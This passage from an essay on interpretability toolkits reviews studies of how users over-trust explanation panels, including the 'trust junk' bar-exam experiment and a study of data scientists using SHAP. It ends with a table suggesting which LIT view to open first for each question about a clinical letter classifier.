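Of these dialogue systems, LLMCheckup comes closest to suggesting the next view. If a user asks for the most important tokens, it suggests a rationale because both belong to the menu category "Explanation", regardless of what the tokens were. But if the top token were a clinic's letterhead, the physician would learn more by removing it and running the model again.

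With the best prompting method, the language models interpreted 64% to 88% of test requests correctly, and the largest model did best. Wang and colleagues ran no user study, so there is no evidence yet that the suggestions help users. Using one model for everything also makes its rationales circular, a problem Rezaee and colleagues warn about.

### When more panels increase trust

A toolkit could show every view at once so that users don't have to choose. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested how extra panels affect people's judgement. Trust junk is material in an explanation that makes a model look more trustworthy without helping anyone assess it.

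The researchers built a model that predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. It predicted failure for every Black man and success for everyone else. Because most candidates pass, the model was still 93.7% accurate. Predicting success for everyone would have been 94.8% accurate.

The researchers divided 83 online participants into three groups and asked each person to judge eight candidates. The first group saw a candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note about where the model came from. The second group also saw accuracy statistics. The third group saw all of this, plus charts comparing the candidate with others and profiles of three similar candidates with their real exam results. All the information shown to participants was correct.

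Participants who saw all the panels agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups combined, a difference of about one candidate in eight. They also gave the model a higher trust score than the group that saw the least, 25.3 against 16.8. In that group, 12 of the 28 participants mentioned problems with race or gender, and fewer did in the other groups. None of the 83 participants worked out the model's full rule.

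The extra panels resembled ordinary toolkit views and included a confusion matrix, but the researchers deliberately left out any view that would have revealed the model's bias. A table of predictions broken down by race and gender would have shown that the model predicted success for 0% of Black men and 100% of everyone else. Participants couldn't ask for that table, whereas a LIT user who thought of it could make it with two clicks. The experiment therefore shows the danger of judging a model by how much information is on the page, but not that people who can choose their own views are misled to the same degree.

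People with training also trust panels too easily. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) planted faults in an income dataset, such as changing the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the dataset's average. They then gave the dataset to 11 data scientists, who each used either SHAP or InterpretML, which shows each feature's effect in a simpler kind of model.

The participants recognised an average of 2.5 of the six problems in the test, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Only four questioned the spike at age 38. One who accepted it said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." This participant was already looking at the right chart, so a better guide to the views wouldn't have helped.

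Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they weren't significantly more likely to express suspicion or to rate the model as less ready for use. Many people in both groups also misunderstood the charts. Only 5.6% accurately described the score axis on the chart for a single prediction, and 1.9% did so for the chart of the whole model. More experienced participants read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model.

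It also helps to write down a prediction before opening a view, as the physician did before her edits. If she expects symptoms to have the highest scores but finds a letterhead at the top, her note makes it harder to explain the result away.

### How far the evidence applies to LIT

Most of this evidence concerns models of tabular data. A ranking of a diabetes model's eight features fits on one line of a chat. A letter has hundreds of words whose effects depend on each other, so a chat reply that lists three of them leaves out much more. InterroLang and LLMCheckup handle text, but no independent study has tested either with domain experts.

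The three comparisons with a dashboard all used Explainer Dashboard, and LIT might have done better or worse. LIT's salience map shows scores for the letter the user selects, and none of LIT's original ten views ranks words for the whole dataset, so a user is less likely to mistake a global ranking for an explanation of one prediction. But LIT's attention and embedding views are harder to read than anything in those studies.

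There appears to be no published controlled study in which domain experts used LIT. The demonstrations by Tenney and colleagues show what its developers can do with it, but not whether a physician, for example, can use it to find a model's faults, how long that takes her, or how often she reports faults that don't exist.

The engineer could run a small test by asking several clinicians to find a shortcut he had planted in a copy of the clinic model. Half would get LIT's standard page, and half would get a version with fewer views and a suggested order for opening them. A handful of clinicians wouldn't be enough to establish which version works better, but watching where they got stuck would probably help him improve the page.

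### A first view for each question

Without a tested guide, the physician can start from the scope of her question. She needs a metric or a confusion matrix for a question about all the letters, and an edit or an attribution for a question about one letter. She should examine the model's components only after she has found an effect to trace. The engineer's set-up checks come before all of these, because an attention view can't explain an error caused by swapped labels or a truncated letter.

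The table below applies this rule to the questions in the hospital example. It follows from what each view can measure, and no user study has tested it.

| The user's question | First view | What to open next |
|---|---|---|
| Which letters does the model get wrong? | Confusion matrix | Data Table, to read the missed urgent letters beside those the model caught |
| Would a different threshold catch more of them? | Scalar Plot of the probabilities | Metrics Table at the new threshold, then the same threshold on the letters set aside |
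| Is the model worse for one clinic? | Metrics Table, sliced by clinic | The number of urgent letters behind each score, then the letters themselves |
| Do the missed letters share something that nobody recorded? | Data Table, to read a sample | Embedding map, then a neighbour search that uses all the dimensions |
| Why did the model call this letter routine? | LIME, or occlusion for a short letter | Datapoint Editor, to make a natural edit to the top word or phrase |
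| Would different wording change the prediction? | Datapoint Editor | The same edit, and a control edit, on other letters |
| Two explainers disagree about a word. Which is right? | Datapoint Editor, to change the word | The explainers' settings, then a planted-shortcut test |
| Which part of the model uses this word? | Ranking of attention heads on the missed letters | Attention view for the top few heads, then a test with each head removed |
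| Is the new model better than the old one? | Confusion matrix of one model's predictions against the other's | Data Table, to read the urgent letters that only the new model misses |
| Why did a text generator recommend a routine appointment? | Sequence salience if the weights are available, otherwise an edited letter | Several new answers to the original and edited letters |
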